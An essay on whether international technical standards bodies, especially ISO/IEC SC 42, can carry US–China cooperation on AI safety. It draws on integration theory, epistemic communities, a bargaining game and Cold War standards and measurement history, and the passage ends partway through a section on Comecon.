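# Technical standards bodies as a channel for US–China cooperation on AI

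## What technical standards bodies do and why they are proposed as a US–China channel

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the committee that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. It first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, under an American chair, Wael William Diab, and met again that October in Sunnyvale, California. Diab is still chair, and his term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists Americans as chair and committee manager, and a Chinese convenor, Ning Sun, for the working group on computational approaches.

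Since that first meeting, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and both governments have come to treat AI as a contest for national power, but the meetings have continued. SC 42's parent committee held its plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed both countries among the voting members. The hosts of SC 42's own plenary in Singapore in April 2026 expected more than 35 national delegations, including those of the United States and China, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Some analysts think the two countries could cooperate on AI safety through committees like these even when their diplomats make no progress. Whether they are right depends largely on what standards are and who writes them.

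### What a standard is and how it gains force

A standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Experts reach consensus on it, and a recognised organisation approves it. ISO and its sister organisation IEC share a similar formal definition, as ISO's *Consumers and Standards* explains. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and doesn't require unanimity. A standards body is an organisation in which experts agree on such documents for others to adopt.

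Many standards describe products, such as the dimensions of a bank card. Others describe test methods, terminology or how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, is of this last type, called a management system standard. It sets out how a company should organise its handling of AI, but not what any particular model must be able to do. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Checking against a standard, whether by test, audit or certificate, is called conformity assessment, and SC 42 has written a separate standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006.

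Standards are voluntary. ISO cannot inspect or fine a company, and a firm that ignores ISO/IEC 42001 breaks no law. A standard gains force when someone with power over the firm refers to it. For instance, a hospital buying diagnostic software can require a certificate in the contract, and the supplier must then meet the standard or lose the sale.

Regulators can do the same through legislation. ISO gives the example of Albania and Malaysia, which make compliance with toy safety standards mandatory. A law can cite a fixed edition of a standard or the latest one. If it cites the latest, a committee that revises the standard also changes what the law requires. Authorities can also use standards indirectly, by keeping an official list and presuming that any product meeting a listed standard complies with the law. European Union product rules work largely this way, and the European standards on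 the list often take over ISO and IEC texts, sometimes with changes. In every case the standard binds only where that law applies.

Trade law also encourages governments to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) treats standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory, but it requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member can try to rebut that presumption. A definition that engineers agree on in SC 42 may therefore later appear in the laws of countries that took little part in writing it.

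The obligation is fairly loose. The agreement lists national security as a legitimate aim, and Washington has justified its chip controls on that ground. The agreement covers goods, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI sold as an online service. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, a history of the negotiations, also traces regulatory uncertainty to the lack of a sufficiently clear definition of "standard".

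### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards organisations, with one member for each country. It had 164 members in 2012 and covers most subjects outside electrical engineering and telecommunications. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical technology. Information technology falls between the two, so they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, whose subcommittee for AI is SC 42. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a plenary in Vladivostok, Russia, in 2017, and the management boards of ISO and IEC finished ratifying the decision in May 2018, a few weeks after the Beijing meeting. By September 2025 SC 42 had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. JTC 1 reported that SC 42 had 49 member countries that must take part and vote (P-members) and 26 observers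 (O-members), with more than 800 experts between them.

A national body represents each member country in ISO or IEC. An American engineer takes part in SC 42 through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, and a Chinese engineer through the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency. ISO is non-governmental, and its members are not government delegations. But many national bodies are part of the state or act under a mandate from it, so private associations and public offices sit on the same committee as formally equal members.

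Two other organisations matter for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies and universities also take part. The IEEE Standards Association belongs to a professional body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its participants are individuals and companies, so no country has a seat. Kerry (2024), in the Brookings Institution paper *Small yards, big tents*, credits the IEEE with some 20 standards on AI and machine learning since 2015. Both organisations, like the World Trade Organization, have liaison status with SC 42, which gives them access to its documents.

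### Low politics and the language of security

Scholars of international relations distinguish between high politics, the matters on which a state believes its security and survival depend, and low politics, which covers trade, transport, technical rules and other business that states treat as less vital. A common source for the distinction is Stanley Hoffmann's 1966 essay "Obstinate or Obsolete?". Hoffmann wanted to explain why Western European countries had merged much of their economic policy but little of their defence and foreign policy. He argued that states will accept some loss of control where the stakes are material and everyone can gain, but prefer to rely on themselves where their vital interests are at stake. Standards for screw threads or shipping containers belong to low politics. AI is harder to place, because a model that helps a clerk write letters may also help an army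 plan an attack.

An issue can also move from one category to the other. In the 1990s, Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues used the term securitization for the process in which a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. The government can then take measures that would be hard to defend in ordinary times, such as secrecy or a ban on trade. In desecuritization, officials stop treating the issue as a threat and it returns to normal bargaining, which may still be hard and thoroughly political. Depoliticized work goes a step further, because specialists decide on technical grounds and no government directs them for national advantage. People who recommend technical talks between the United States and China often have both steps in mind without distinguishing them.

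### The proposal

One argument for using standards bodies is that official talks have a poor record. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the American side sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed because of unrelated issues. Standards committees are less prone to both problems because each country sends people who know the draft under discussion, and the draft gives them a specific subject other than disputes such as Taiwan or tariffs.

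Advocates expect such a committee to produce a shared vocabulary first. Early on, SC 42 was using five definitions of "artificial intelligence". At the Dublin plenary in April 2019, its working group on foundations replaced them with one, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Two governments that want to warn each other about an AI "incident" need to mean roughly the same events by the word. SC 42 has since taken on a project on reporting AI incidents.

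Standards work brings participants into regular contact. SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year, with about 250 people attending, half of them in person, and its subgroups hold calls in between. At its 2018 meeting in Sunnyvale, the committee assigned two Chinese proposals on big data to a working group and confirmed an American editor for a report on trustworthy AI. Six months later, it confirmed a Chinese editor for a report on computational methods. The hope is that people who have argued over each other's drafts for several years will know whom to call, though attendance figures alone cannot confirm this.

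Shared test methods are probably the most valuable thing for safety that standards bodies are expected to produce. If laboratories in both countries measure a dangerous tendency in the same way, each can understand the other's results and, with access to the model, repeat them. Singapore has already proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for two ways of testing generative AI: benchmarking, in which a model completes a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Two other standards in the same series now refer to benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests.

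This work would take place largely outside political leaders' attention. Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, described standards as "quiet infrastructure", according to Batam News Asia's *Global AI Rules Singapore Leads First GenAI Testing Standard* (2026). The political argument for a quiet channel is that it does not need a president's support, so it would not be harmed by losing it. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts AI research contacts with climate diplomacy, which depended on support from top leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew it in his first term. A dialogue on AI between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019, has gone through twelve rounds. However, its participants are scholars and former officials who, unlike members of standards bodies, do not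 have to agree on a text.

Several institutes have argued for different forms of technical or standards-based cooperation. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* does so most directly, recommending that the two governments and their companies explore standards-setting discussions on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, either in existing bodies such as ISO or in new ones. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes several possible groupings for standards on advanced AI. One aims at consensus between the United States and China, perhaps with allied countries joining, and another copies the broad membership of SC 42. The paper treats them as compatible, so a narrower US–China agreement could exist alongside SC 42's work.

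Others propose a government channel. An article in The Diplomat (2024) argued that an official working group could share standards and procedures for testing AI, that this was politically achievable, and that leaving security out would make negotiation more candid. In a report by China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, an adviser to the George H. W. Bush Foundation for US-China Relations called on both governments to align safety standards for advanced models. A commentary in China-US Focus, an online magazine about relations between the two countries, argued that collaboration between scientists on benchmarks and testing protocols could help "depoliticize the dialogue". Beijing's stated position is similar. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, says that China has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement instead of politicized discussion,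 but has not published a clear agenda.

There is also a security argument for the proposal. American officials worry that safety cooperation will give China useful technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges that this danger is smaller in talks on nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks and the "red lines" at which a model's behaviour warrants more concern, than in technical safety work. By that reasoning, the two countries could write a management system standard together fairly safely. A detailed test for dangerous capabilities would be more useful, but developing it together might also reveal more technical knowledge.

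One doubt about the proposal is whether standards work is really depoliticized. Functionalist political theorists have long expected technical cooperation to stay separate from politics and even to soften it, but leaders pay more attention to AI standards than the committees' low profile suggests. As Kerry observes, the United States, the European Union and China have all named standards as critical to their strategies for AI and other emerging technologies, and China organises its standards work under the leadership of the Communist Party. In 2019, American export controls on the Chinese company Huawei made American engineers unsure what they could lawfully discuss in standards meetings. The subject matter has also never been purely technical. At SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing, the delegates asked ISO to lift an exclusion of "societal concerns" from the committee's programme, and ISO's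 management board agreed.

The other doubt is whether standards work covers catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from advanced AI, such as misuse that kills many people or the loss of human control over AI systems. Much of SC 42's output deals with data quality, bias, management and audit. Its 2025 business plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most kinds of intellectual work, but only as a "potential AGI related topic" that the Chinese-led working group might take up in five years or more, which is a long time given how fast the technology is moving. The two doubts are connected. If the committees have kept working because leaders saw little at stake in them, taking up the gravest risks would give leaders a reason to step in.

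## Why technical work might stay apart from politics, and why it might not

In his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*, the Romanian-born British scholar David Mitrany gave the best-known early argument that specialists can cooperate while their governments quarrel. His theory, functionalism, holds that states grow used to cooperating by solving practical problems together through specialised bodies. Later theorists revised it heavily. Some reject its starting point, arguing that a technical rule usually benefits some countries more than others, which gives governments something to fight over.

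### Mitrany's functionalism

Mitrany wrote during the Second World War, when many people were drafting constitutions for a new league or federation of states. He thought this was the wrong place to start. A federation requires governments to give up sovereignty all at once, including over the matters they guard most closely. It also needs a boundary, and a federation of only some countries may become a larger rival to the rest.

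Mitrany's alternative starts with needs that already cross borders, such as rail transport, shipping, aviation and broadcasting. For each need, the governments concerned create an agency with authority over that activity alone. The activity determines which countries belong and what powers the agency has, so a railway agency might cover one continent and a shipping agency the world. Specialists run the agency, and a government that joins gives up only a small part of its sovereignty. One of Mitrany's models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which manages a river system across seven American states without moving any state border.

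Over time, people come to rely on the agencies' services and want to keep them. Agencies in neighbouring fields have to coordinate, and governments set up more of them. Eventually so much of ordinary life depends on the network that each country would lose more from a war than it could win, and people give the agencies some of the loyalty they once gave only to their state. Mitrany thought countries did not have to settle their political quarrels first, because he expected those quarrels to matter less as the network grew.

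*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, finds his book still topical but argues that he took too rational a view of how states behave. It also argues that he trusted common needs so much that he seemed to think experts could settle political conflicts by debating them. The history of standards gives him mixed support. The IEC, founded in 1906, had British, French and German members before the First World War. It survived both world wars, which shows that technical bodies can last, but it did not prevent either war.

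Peter Haas (1992) reviewed research on technical cooperation after 1945 in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about experts in world politics. He concluded that outcomes in technical matters had differed little from those in high politics, contrary to Mitrany's hopes. Officials had been no more willing to give up autonomy in technical fields than in security, and they became less willing as they learned the political drawbacks of coordination. Foreign ministries often resisted when technical ministries moved into their areas of responsibility.

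SC 42 is also weaker than the agencies Mitrany had in mind, which governments would give the power to run services. Its standards are voluntary, so governments risk little by letting engineers attend. But few people depend on the committee as passengers depend on a railway, so it has little chance to build the habits and loyalties that, in Mitrany's theory, slowly change politics.

### Ernst Haas and spillover

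Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley and Peter Haas's father, shared Mitrany's interest in practical cooperation but doubted that anyone could separate technical questions from political ones. He thought people cooperate because they expect to gain, so a theory of integration should start from self-interest. Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009) credits the theory mainly to Haas and Leon Lindberg, who developed it in the late 1950s and early 1960s in response to the European Coal and Steel Community and the European Economic Community.

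The central mechanism in neofunctionalism is spillover, in which cooperation spreads from one technical field to others and finally to politics. In the early 1950s, six European governments put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. A shared steel market works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, so producers who wanted the market to work had reason to ask for common transport rules too. The High Authority's officials also gained from a wider remit and could broker the deals. According to the theory, as more decisions moved to the new institutions, business groups and trade unions would lobby those institutions and, in time, shift some of their expectations from national capitals to them. Cooperation on coal and steel had already spilled over into other fields by 1958, when Haas published *The Uniting of Europe*. Niemann and Schmitter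 date the theory's best years to the period up to the mid-1960s.

Then France boycotted the Community's main council for about seven months in 1965 and 1966, largely because President Charles de Gaulle would not accept more majority voting. Haas admitted that he had underrated nationalism. In 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. A year later, in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) argued that a new style of decision-making, which he called "fragmented issue linkage", was competing with the step-by-step habits his theory had assumed. Governments facing rapid industrial change were trying to connect problems and avoid piecemeal solutions, and he no longer expected this to produce any final set of regional institutions.

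Some scholars think critics have treated neofunctionalism unfairly. In *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, Rosamond defends Haas's version as a dynamic theory and objects to the static, simplified one that students usually learn. On that reading, spillover depends on conditions, so its failure in one place does not rule it out elsewhere.

The conditions for spillover look poor in AI standards. AI is a better example of a turbulent industry than any Haas saw in 1976. ISO and IEC also have no equivalent of the High Authority to broker a larger deal between Washington and Beijing, because their fairly small secretariats in Geneva coordinate work that mostly begins with members' initiatives. Pressure from business is a more likely source of spillover. A company that has paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in one country would like customers in another to accept it, and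 may lobby for governments to recognise each other's auditors. But few of the leading AI laboratories sell their models in both the United States and China, so the companies with the most advanced systems have the least reason to lobby for this.

### Experts with a shared project

Peter Haas shifted attention from institutions to the experts themselves. An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

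- normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would have which effects;
- notions of validity, meaning common criteria for weighing and testing knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practices directed at a set of problems, presumably because members think human welfare will improve as a result.

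A community of experts gains influence when leaders are uncertain. A leader who does not understand a problem cannot easily tell what the national interest in it is, and a crisis often makes this plain. Experts help to define that interest by explaining the problem's causes and likely consequences. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the crisis. If members of the same community advise two governments, the governments' policies may converge without either forcing the other.

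Peter Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups and professions. Unlike an interest group, an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined its members' causal beliefs. In the politics of whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but industry managers and environmental campaigners did not. Members of a profession share training and methods but not values about policy. Economists as a whole are a profession, although a school such as the Keynesians might qualify as an epistemic community.

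Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent to AI safety. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), in the same journal issue, analyses how it developed. The experts were American, and included economists such as Thomas Schelling and physicists who advised the White House. No two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war, so the experts' ideas about how one might start rested on theory and abstract models. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, had directed the staff of a study of civil and military defence, which convinced him that no defensive effort could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. The group concluded from such reasoning that each side would be safer if neither tried to escape retaliation, though most senior military officers found the theories odd.

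The US government nevertheless chose these ideas as its basis for negotiation. They spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Adler stresses that the community was national and that politicians chose its ideas over rival ones. He also found that it contained several factions that agreed on enough to act together. But politicians can reverse their choices, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

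Researchers have tested the concept of epistemic communities less than its fame suggests. Cross (2013) writes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the concept had not evolved much since the 1992 volume, and that most research consisted of single case studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists. Such studies can show that experts sometimes change policy, but they are a poor guide to how often experts try and fail.

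### Whether AI standards experts form such a community

Shared notions of validity are the element of Peter Haas's four that AI standards experts come closest to meeting. Engineers from both countries accept that a test should be repeatable, that a sample should represent the population it comes from, and that anyone proposing a method should explain how it works. ISO and IEC reinforce this by asking for technical reasons when a national body objects to a draft. Agreement is still less complete than in older fields such as electrical measurement. SC 42 is still working out how to benchmark and red-team generative AI, and until it finishes, two competent experts can disagree about what the same test result shows.

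Their beliefs about what causes everyday failures overlap. Few would dispute that unrepresentative training data can make a system less accurate for some groups, or that a company that keeps no records will struggle to trace a fault. There is less overlap on catastrophic risk. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems are likely to escape human control, what would cause this and which early signs to look for. The arms controllers shared a theory even though they similarly lacked direct evidence.

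Values are harder to judge. The delegates' early request to cover societal concerns suggests some shared sense of responsibility. Members also use the word "trustworthy" without much difficulty, but they could agree on a word this broad and still disagree about, for example, how far a government should be able to use AI to watch its own citizens. I expect members to share values on preventing accidents but not on surveillance or political speech.

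Of the elements of an epistemic community, SC 42 most clearly lacks a common policy enterprise. Its members all work on the same published standards, but for different reasons. An auditing firm may want a market for certificates, a software company fewer obstacles to exports, and a safety researcher better tests. Peter Haas suggested that collaboration across borders is strong evidence of an epistemic community when no material interest binds the participants. Büthe and Mattli (2010) report in *Standards for global markets* that most experts in ISO and IEC come from industry and that their firms pay for them to take part. A company's delegate who loses an argument about causes will probably stay on the committee and keep defending the company's product.

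AI standards experts therefore look more like a profession than an epistemic community. Researchers in both countries who work on loss of control fit the second description better, since they are more likely to share a theory of what could go wrong and a wish to prevent it. If Adler's case is a guide, they would also need a government to choose their ideas, which a seat on a standards committee does not provide.

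### Bargaining over the gains

Krasner (1991) sets out the opposing theory in *Global Communications and National Power*, a study of broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. Krasner found that states could see several outcomes that were better than having no rules, but disagreed about which to choose. Many scholars of international institutions had instead assumed that states fail to cooperate because they lack information or cannot trust each other, and so miss an outcome that would be better for all.

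The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no country can do better unless another does worse. Engineers can help countries reach it by finding solutions that leave no mutual gains unused. But technical expertise isn't enough to choose a point on the frontier, because moving along it benefits one side at the other's expense. Krasner argues that power decides which point is chosen. A strong state may determine who takes part, who moves first, or what the others stand to lose by refusing.

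Büthe and Mattli give electrical plugs as a simple example. A common design would help trade and, in some countries, safety. But every country wants the others to replace their sockets, and the world still has many kinds of plug. Technical arguments can also disguise commercial ones. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was different.

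Some sociologists take nearly the opposite view of ISO and IEC. Büthe and Mattli cite Thomas Loya and John Boli, who saw standard-setting as a search for the objectively best solution by experts largely free of both states and firms. In *Setting International Standards: Technological Rationality or Primacy of Power?* (2003), Mattli and Büthe treat it as a coordination problem, in which everyone loses if no standard emerges but some gain more than others from the one that does. They argue that influence depends on how well a country's standards organisations fit the international ones.

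A survey in 2001 and 2002 drew 1,385 responses from standards managers and experts in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Of the European firms, 93 per cent agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of the American firms. Neither a contest of power nor a neutral search for the best solution explains this gap. The United States and Europe had similar economic power, so a contest of power should have left their firms about equally satisfied, and a neutral search should not have favoured either. American firms also reported more often that first proposals for ISO and IEC standards differed from their existing practice.

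Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how each side organises its standards work. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells its firms about proposals and settles on one position. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of which compete and treat information as something to sell. European and American firms both said that getting involved early was the main reason they succeeded in changing a draft. Büthe and Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that timely information and a single national voice matter more than a country's economic weight. They still regard the process as political, with the politics ["conducted in technical language"](The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011)).

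The survey did not cover China, and none of its five industries was software. If the theory carries over, China should do well, because the Standardization Administration of China can collect views and present one position. American companies may have better technology but still arrive late or divided. ISO and IEC procedure offers some protection against overt political instruction, because a committee can overrule an objection made without technical reasons. A government that wants to block a draft therefore needs an engineer who can provide technical reasons for objecting.

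### A coordination game with rivalry

A small game shows how rivalry between governments changes this bargaining. Suppose the United States and China can agree on standard A, which suits American companies, or standard B, which suits Chinese ones. The numbers are invented and measure how much each country gains. In the last two columns, China also dislikes American gains, so its payoff is reduced by *k* times the American payoff.

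| Outcome | US payoff | China payoff | Value to China | Value to China if *k* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 4 | 2 | 2 − 4*k* | 0 |
| Standard B | 2 | 4 | 4 − 2*k* | 3 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 − *k* | ½ |

When *k* is zero, each country cares only about its own payoff. Both prefer either standard to none, but they disagree about which is better. Even a committee with no power is useful in this case, because it lets them talk. Without talking, they might end up in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each backing its own favourite three times in four. They would then choose the same standard only three times in eight and average 1.75 each, which is less than the 2 a country gets when they agree on the other's favourite.

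Rivalry changes the answer. China accepts A only if it values A at least as highly as no agreement:

2 − 4*k* ≥ 1 − *k*, so 1 ≥ 3*k*, and *k* ≤ ⅓.

At *k* = ½, China refuses A even though A would double its payoff. By the same calculation, the United States refuses B when its *k* is above one third. Each country can then block the standard the other prefers, and both end up with a payoff of 1, even if engineers find no technical fault in either standard.

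Compared with no agreement, A gives China 1 more and the United States 3 more, and China accepts A only if *k* is no larger than the ratio of its gain to the US gain, which is one third. Both countries would accept a compromise standard that gave each of them 3 for any *k* up to 1, because their gains would be equal. The same is true of a trade in which they adopted A for one product and B for another of the same size, provided each trusted the other to keep its half. Agreement is also easier to reach when the alternative is worse. If each country got nothing without an agreement, China would accept A for any *k* up to ½.

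This is a reason to expect safety standards to do better than commercial ones, at least where an accident would hurt both countries about equally. It also explains why a fairly small amount of rivalry is enough to stop a useful safety test if developing the test would teach one side much more than the other.

In ISO, however, one country may be unable to block a standard, which gives it less reason to boycott. Suppose the rest of the world will adopt A anyway, and that if China stays out, the United States gets 3 and China gets 1. Joining would add 1 to each country's payoff, so China would join for any *k* up to 1.

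Who sets *k* matters as much as its size. Engineers who want a working standard may care very little about the other country's gains, while security officials may care a great deal. Functionalists in effect assume that the engineers will decide. Once leaders securitize an issue, security officials are likely to take over, and a draft that was acceptable last year may fail even if its text is unchanged.

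### What each theory predicts

Continued contact during a political crisis does little to separate the theories. Functionalists expect engineers to keep meeting because their work is practical. Krasner's theory is also consistent with this, since both countries may still gain from a common rule and neither wants the other to write it alone. The progress of individual drafts would be better evidence. If technical work is separate from politics, drafts should advance at much the same pace whichever country gains most from them. If rivalry matters, drafts that benefit both countries about equally should advance while those that favor one country stall, even with the same people attending.

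Under Peter Haas's theory, whether a crisis gives experts influence depends on the type of crisis. A serious AI accident might give leaders a new reason to consult AI experts, while a dispute over Taiwan would not. Experts who already agreed on the accident's causes could then gain influence quickly. Evidence for the theory would be that both governments adopted the same explanation of the danger in national policy, and perhaps that experts in each country publicly opposed their own government on the same grounds.

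Voting records can help show whether delegates vote on technical judgement or by alliance. If they vote on technical judgement, a country's position should vary from draft to draft, allies should often disagree, and an objection should disappear once somebody answers it. Commercial bargaining would also divide allies, since American and European companies compete, but countries' positions would follow their companies' interests. If America's allies voted with it regardless of the subject, security rivalry would be the better explanation. Unanimous votes are weak evidence for any of these explanations, because delegates may have settled the argument months earlier. Büthe and Mattli's work suggests checking instead whose existing practice the first draft resembles.

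Neofunctionalism makes the most ambitious prediction, that cooperation will spread to harder subjects. Work on terminology might lead to shared tests, and shared tests to an agreement on reporting incidents. This counts as spillover only if the earlier work creates the demand for the later work. For example, laboratories might find that they cannot compare test results without agreeing on what access testers should have. If presidents agree on incident reporting first and then ask a committee to fill in the details, politics has driven the technical work, the reverse of what Ernst Haas predicted.

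## What East–West cooperation in standards and measurement achieved in the Cold War

American and Soviet engineers belonged to the same standards organisations from the founding of ISO in 1946–47 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Their shared membership is the closest historical parallel to the US–China contacts in SC 42, and provides a much longer test of the theories than AI has so far. Laboratories on both sides brought their electrical units into agreement to about one part in a million, but eleven years of meetings on colour television ended with Europe using two incompatible systems.

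### How the Soviet Union helped found ISO

ISO grew out of the United Nations Standards Coordinating Committee, which Allied standards organisations set up in 1944 to align their work. *The Economist* estimated that differences between British and American screw threads alone had added at least £25 million to the cost of the war. A Russian observer attended the meetings that drew up the committee's rules, and the Soviet Union later became a member, according to *Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy, 2007), which draws on the archives of ISO and of ANSI's predecessor, the American Standards Association.

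When the committee met in New York in October 1945 to plan a permanent successor, Soviet observers came only on the last day. The Soviet Union sent a full delegation to the next conference, in Paris in the summer of 1946. An American delegate's report attributes the change to a political decision, saying the Russians had written that the "higher authorities of the Soviet Government" had decided to join all important international technical meetings.

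In Paris, the Soviet delegates asked for Russian to have the same standing as English and French. When the others refused, the Soviets asked the French and American delegates to stay behind after the meeting, and this smaller group agreed that Russian would be an official language if the Soviet member did the translating and publishing itself. Russian gained fully equal status in 1954. Moscow also wanted five permanent seats on ISO's council, as on the UN Security Council. It settled for five seats held for the first five years by the standards bodies of China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union.

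Delegates from 25 countries met in London in October 1946 to create ISO. ISO dates its formal establishment to 23 February 1947 and says it began with 67 technical committees. In the same period, the Soviet Union withdrew from talks on the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and a planned trade organisation, which it condemned as "branches of Wall Street". Yates and Murphy find it surprising that the private-sector leaders who dominated the ISO talks could accommodate Soviet concerns more easily than government negotiators.

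One likely reason is that ISO asked so little of its members. It could only publish recommendations, and any member could block one by dissenting. The British guarded their freedom at least as closely as the Soviets did. When a Chinese delegate proposed a way to handle the choice between metric and imperial units, the leading British delegate said his country would not even discuss it.

Soviet officials later presided over ISO, from 1962 to 1964 and again from 1977 to 1979. The IEC, which had joined ISO as its electrical division but kept its name and technical autonomy, had a Romanian president in the 1960s and a Soviet one in the 1970s. These posts show that Western members accepted Soviet colleagues, but not how much Soviet engineers shaped the standards. Soviet experts also may not have been acting independently. In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*,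 Silva Neto and Kojevnikov describe how Soviet scientists returned to international meetings in the mid-1950s after several years of isolation. A few individuals went first, but Soviet participation soon became official and strategic.

### Comparing units without trusting governments

Metrology, the science of measurement, had international institutions long before the Cold War. In 1875, seventeen countries, including the United States and the Russian Empire, signed the Metre Convention and created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), just outside Paris. Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* describes the bureau as originally a means of reconciling France and Germany after their war of 1870–71.

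A committee of 18 scientists, each of a different nationality, supervises the bureau. The members do not represent their countries, according to *The International Bureau of Weights and Measures 1875-1975* (1975), the National Bureau of Standards' English edition of the bureau's centennial history. The history describes the bureau as a neutral scientific arbiter when national sensitivities hinder agreement.

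The bureau's electrical work shows how laboratories in countries hostile to each other could compare their units. Each national laboratory maintained its own ohm as a set of wire coils and its own volt as a set of chemical cells. The coils' resistance and the cells' voltage drift slowly, so a laboratory working alone could not easily tell whether its units had changed. From 1932, laboratories sent coils and cells to the bureau for comparison, at first every two years and from 1957 every three years.

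A laboratory first measured the travelling coils against its own reference. The bureau's staff then measured them against the bureau's reference and sent them back, and the laboratory measured them again to check that the journey had not changed them. The cells were so sensitive to shock that laboratories often shipped them in cases with swinging mounts to keep them upright.

Suppose the American laboratory's figure for its coil is 2 millionths of an ohm above the bureau's figure for the same coil, and the Soviet laboratory's figure for a different coil is 1 millionth below the bureau's. These numbers are invented, but the method is the real one:

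(US − BIPM) − (USSR − BIPM) = 2 − (−1) = 3.

The same coil would therefore measure 3 millionths of an ohm more in the American laboratory than in the Soviet one. Neither laboratory had to admit the other's inspectors or trust the other's account of its methods. A laboratory could misreport its own figure, but it would then lose a reliable check on its own standards, and getting that check was the main reason to take part. The exchange also gave away very little, because radar and radio factories both need an accurate ohm and the other side could not tell from a coil which of them would use it.

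Politics affected this work. In 1947 both of Germany's official copies of the metre went to a new measures office in East Berlin, in the Soviet occupation zone, according to Heise's *Numbers, please! The three original German meters*. The bureau's results for 1950 to 1973 still include the Soviet and American laboratories and those of both German states. The 1973 round involved 11 laboratories and took about four months. To compare 42 of the one-ohm coils, the staff made 99 measurements and then repeated them so that any steady drift would roughly cancel out.

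On 1 January 1969 the International Bureau of Weights and Measures lowered its reference for the volt by 11 parts in a million. All the national laboratories in the comparisons except East Germany's corrected theirs to match. The National Bureau of Standards volume reports that, with similar corrections to the ohm, national units agreed for the first time to about one part in a million almost everywhere in the world.

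Physicists were also finding ways to do without the shipments. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that a junction between two superconductors, when exposed to radiation of frequency *f*, would produce voltages only in exact steps:

*V* = *nhf* / 2*e*,

where *n* is a whole number, *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the charge of an electron. Any laboratory that can build such a junction and measure a frequency can produce the same volt, whatever its government's relations with the others.

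### Separate standards and the Western embargo

The Soviet Union also built a standards system within its own bloc. In 1949 it founded Comecon, the socialist trade organisation, with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. UNIDO's *Institutional Mechanism for Economic and Industrial Co-operation Among Member Countries* (1979) explains that Comecon had no supranational powers and coordinated its members' economic plans so that countries could specialise in different products. This specialisation created a demand for common standards because a Polish factory making parts for Czechoslovak machines, for example, needed to use the same dimensions and tolerances as its customer. Comecon had its own standardisation institute, and a 1974 convention obliged members to apply Comecon standards.

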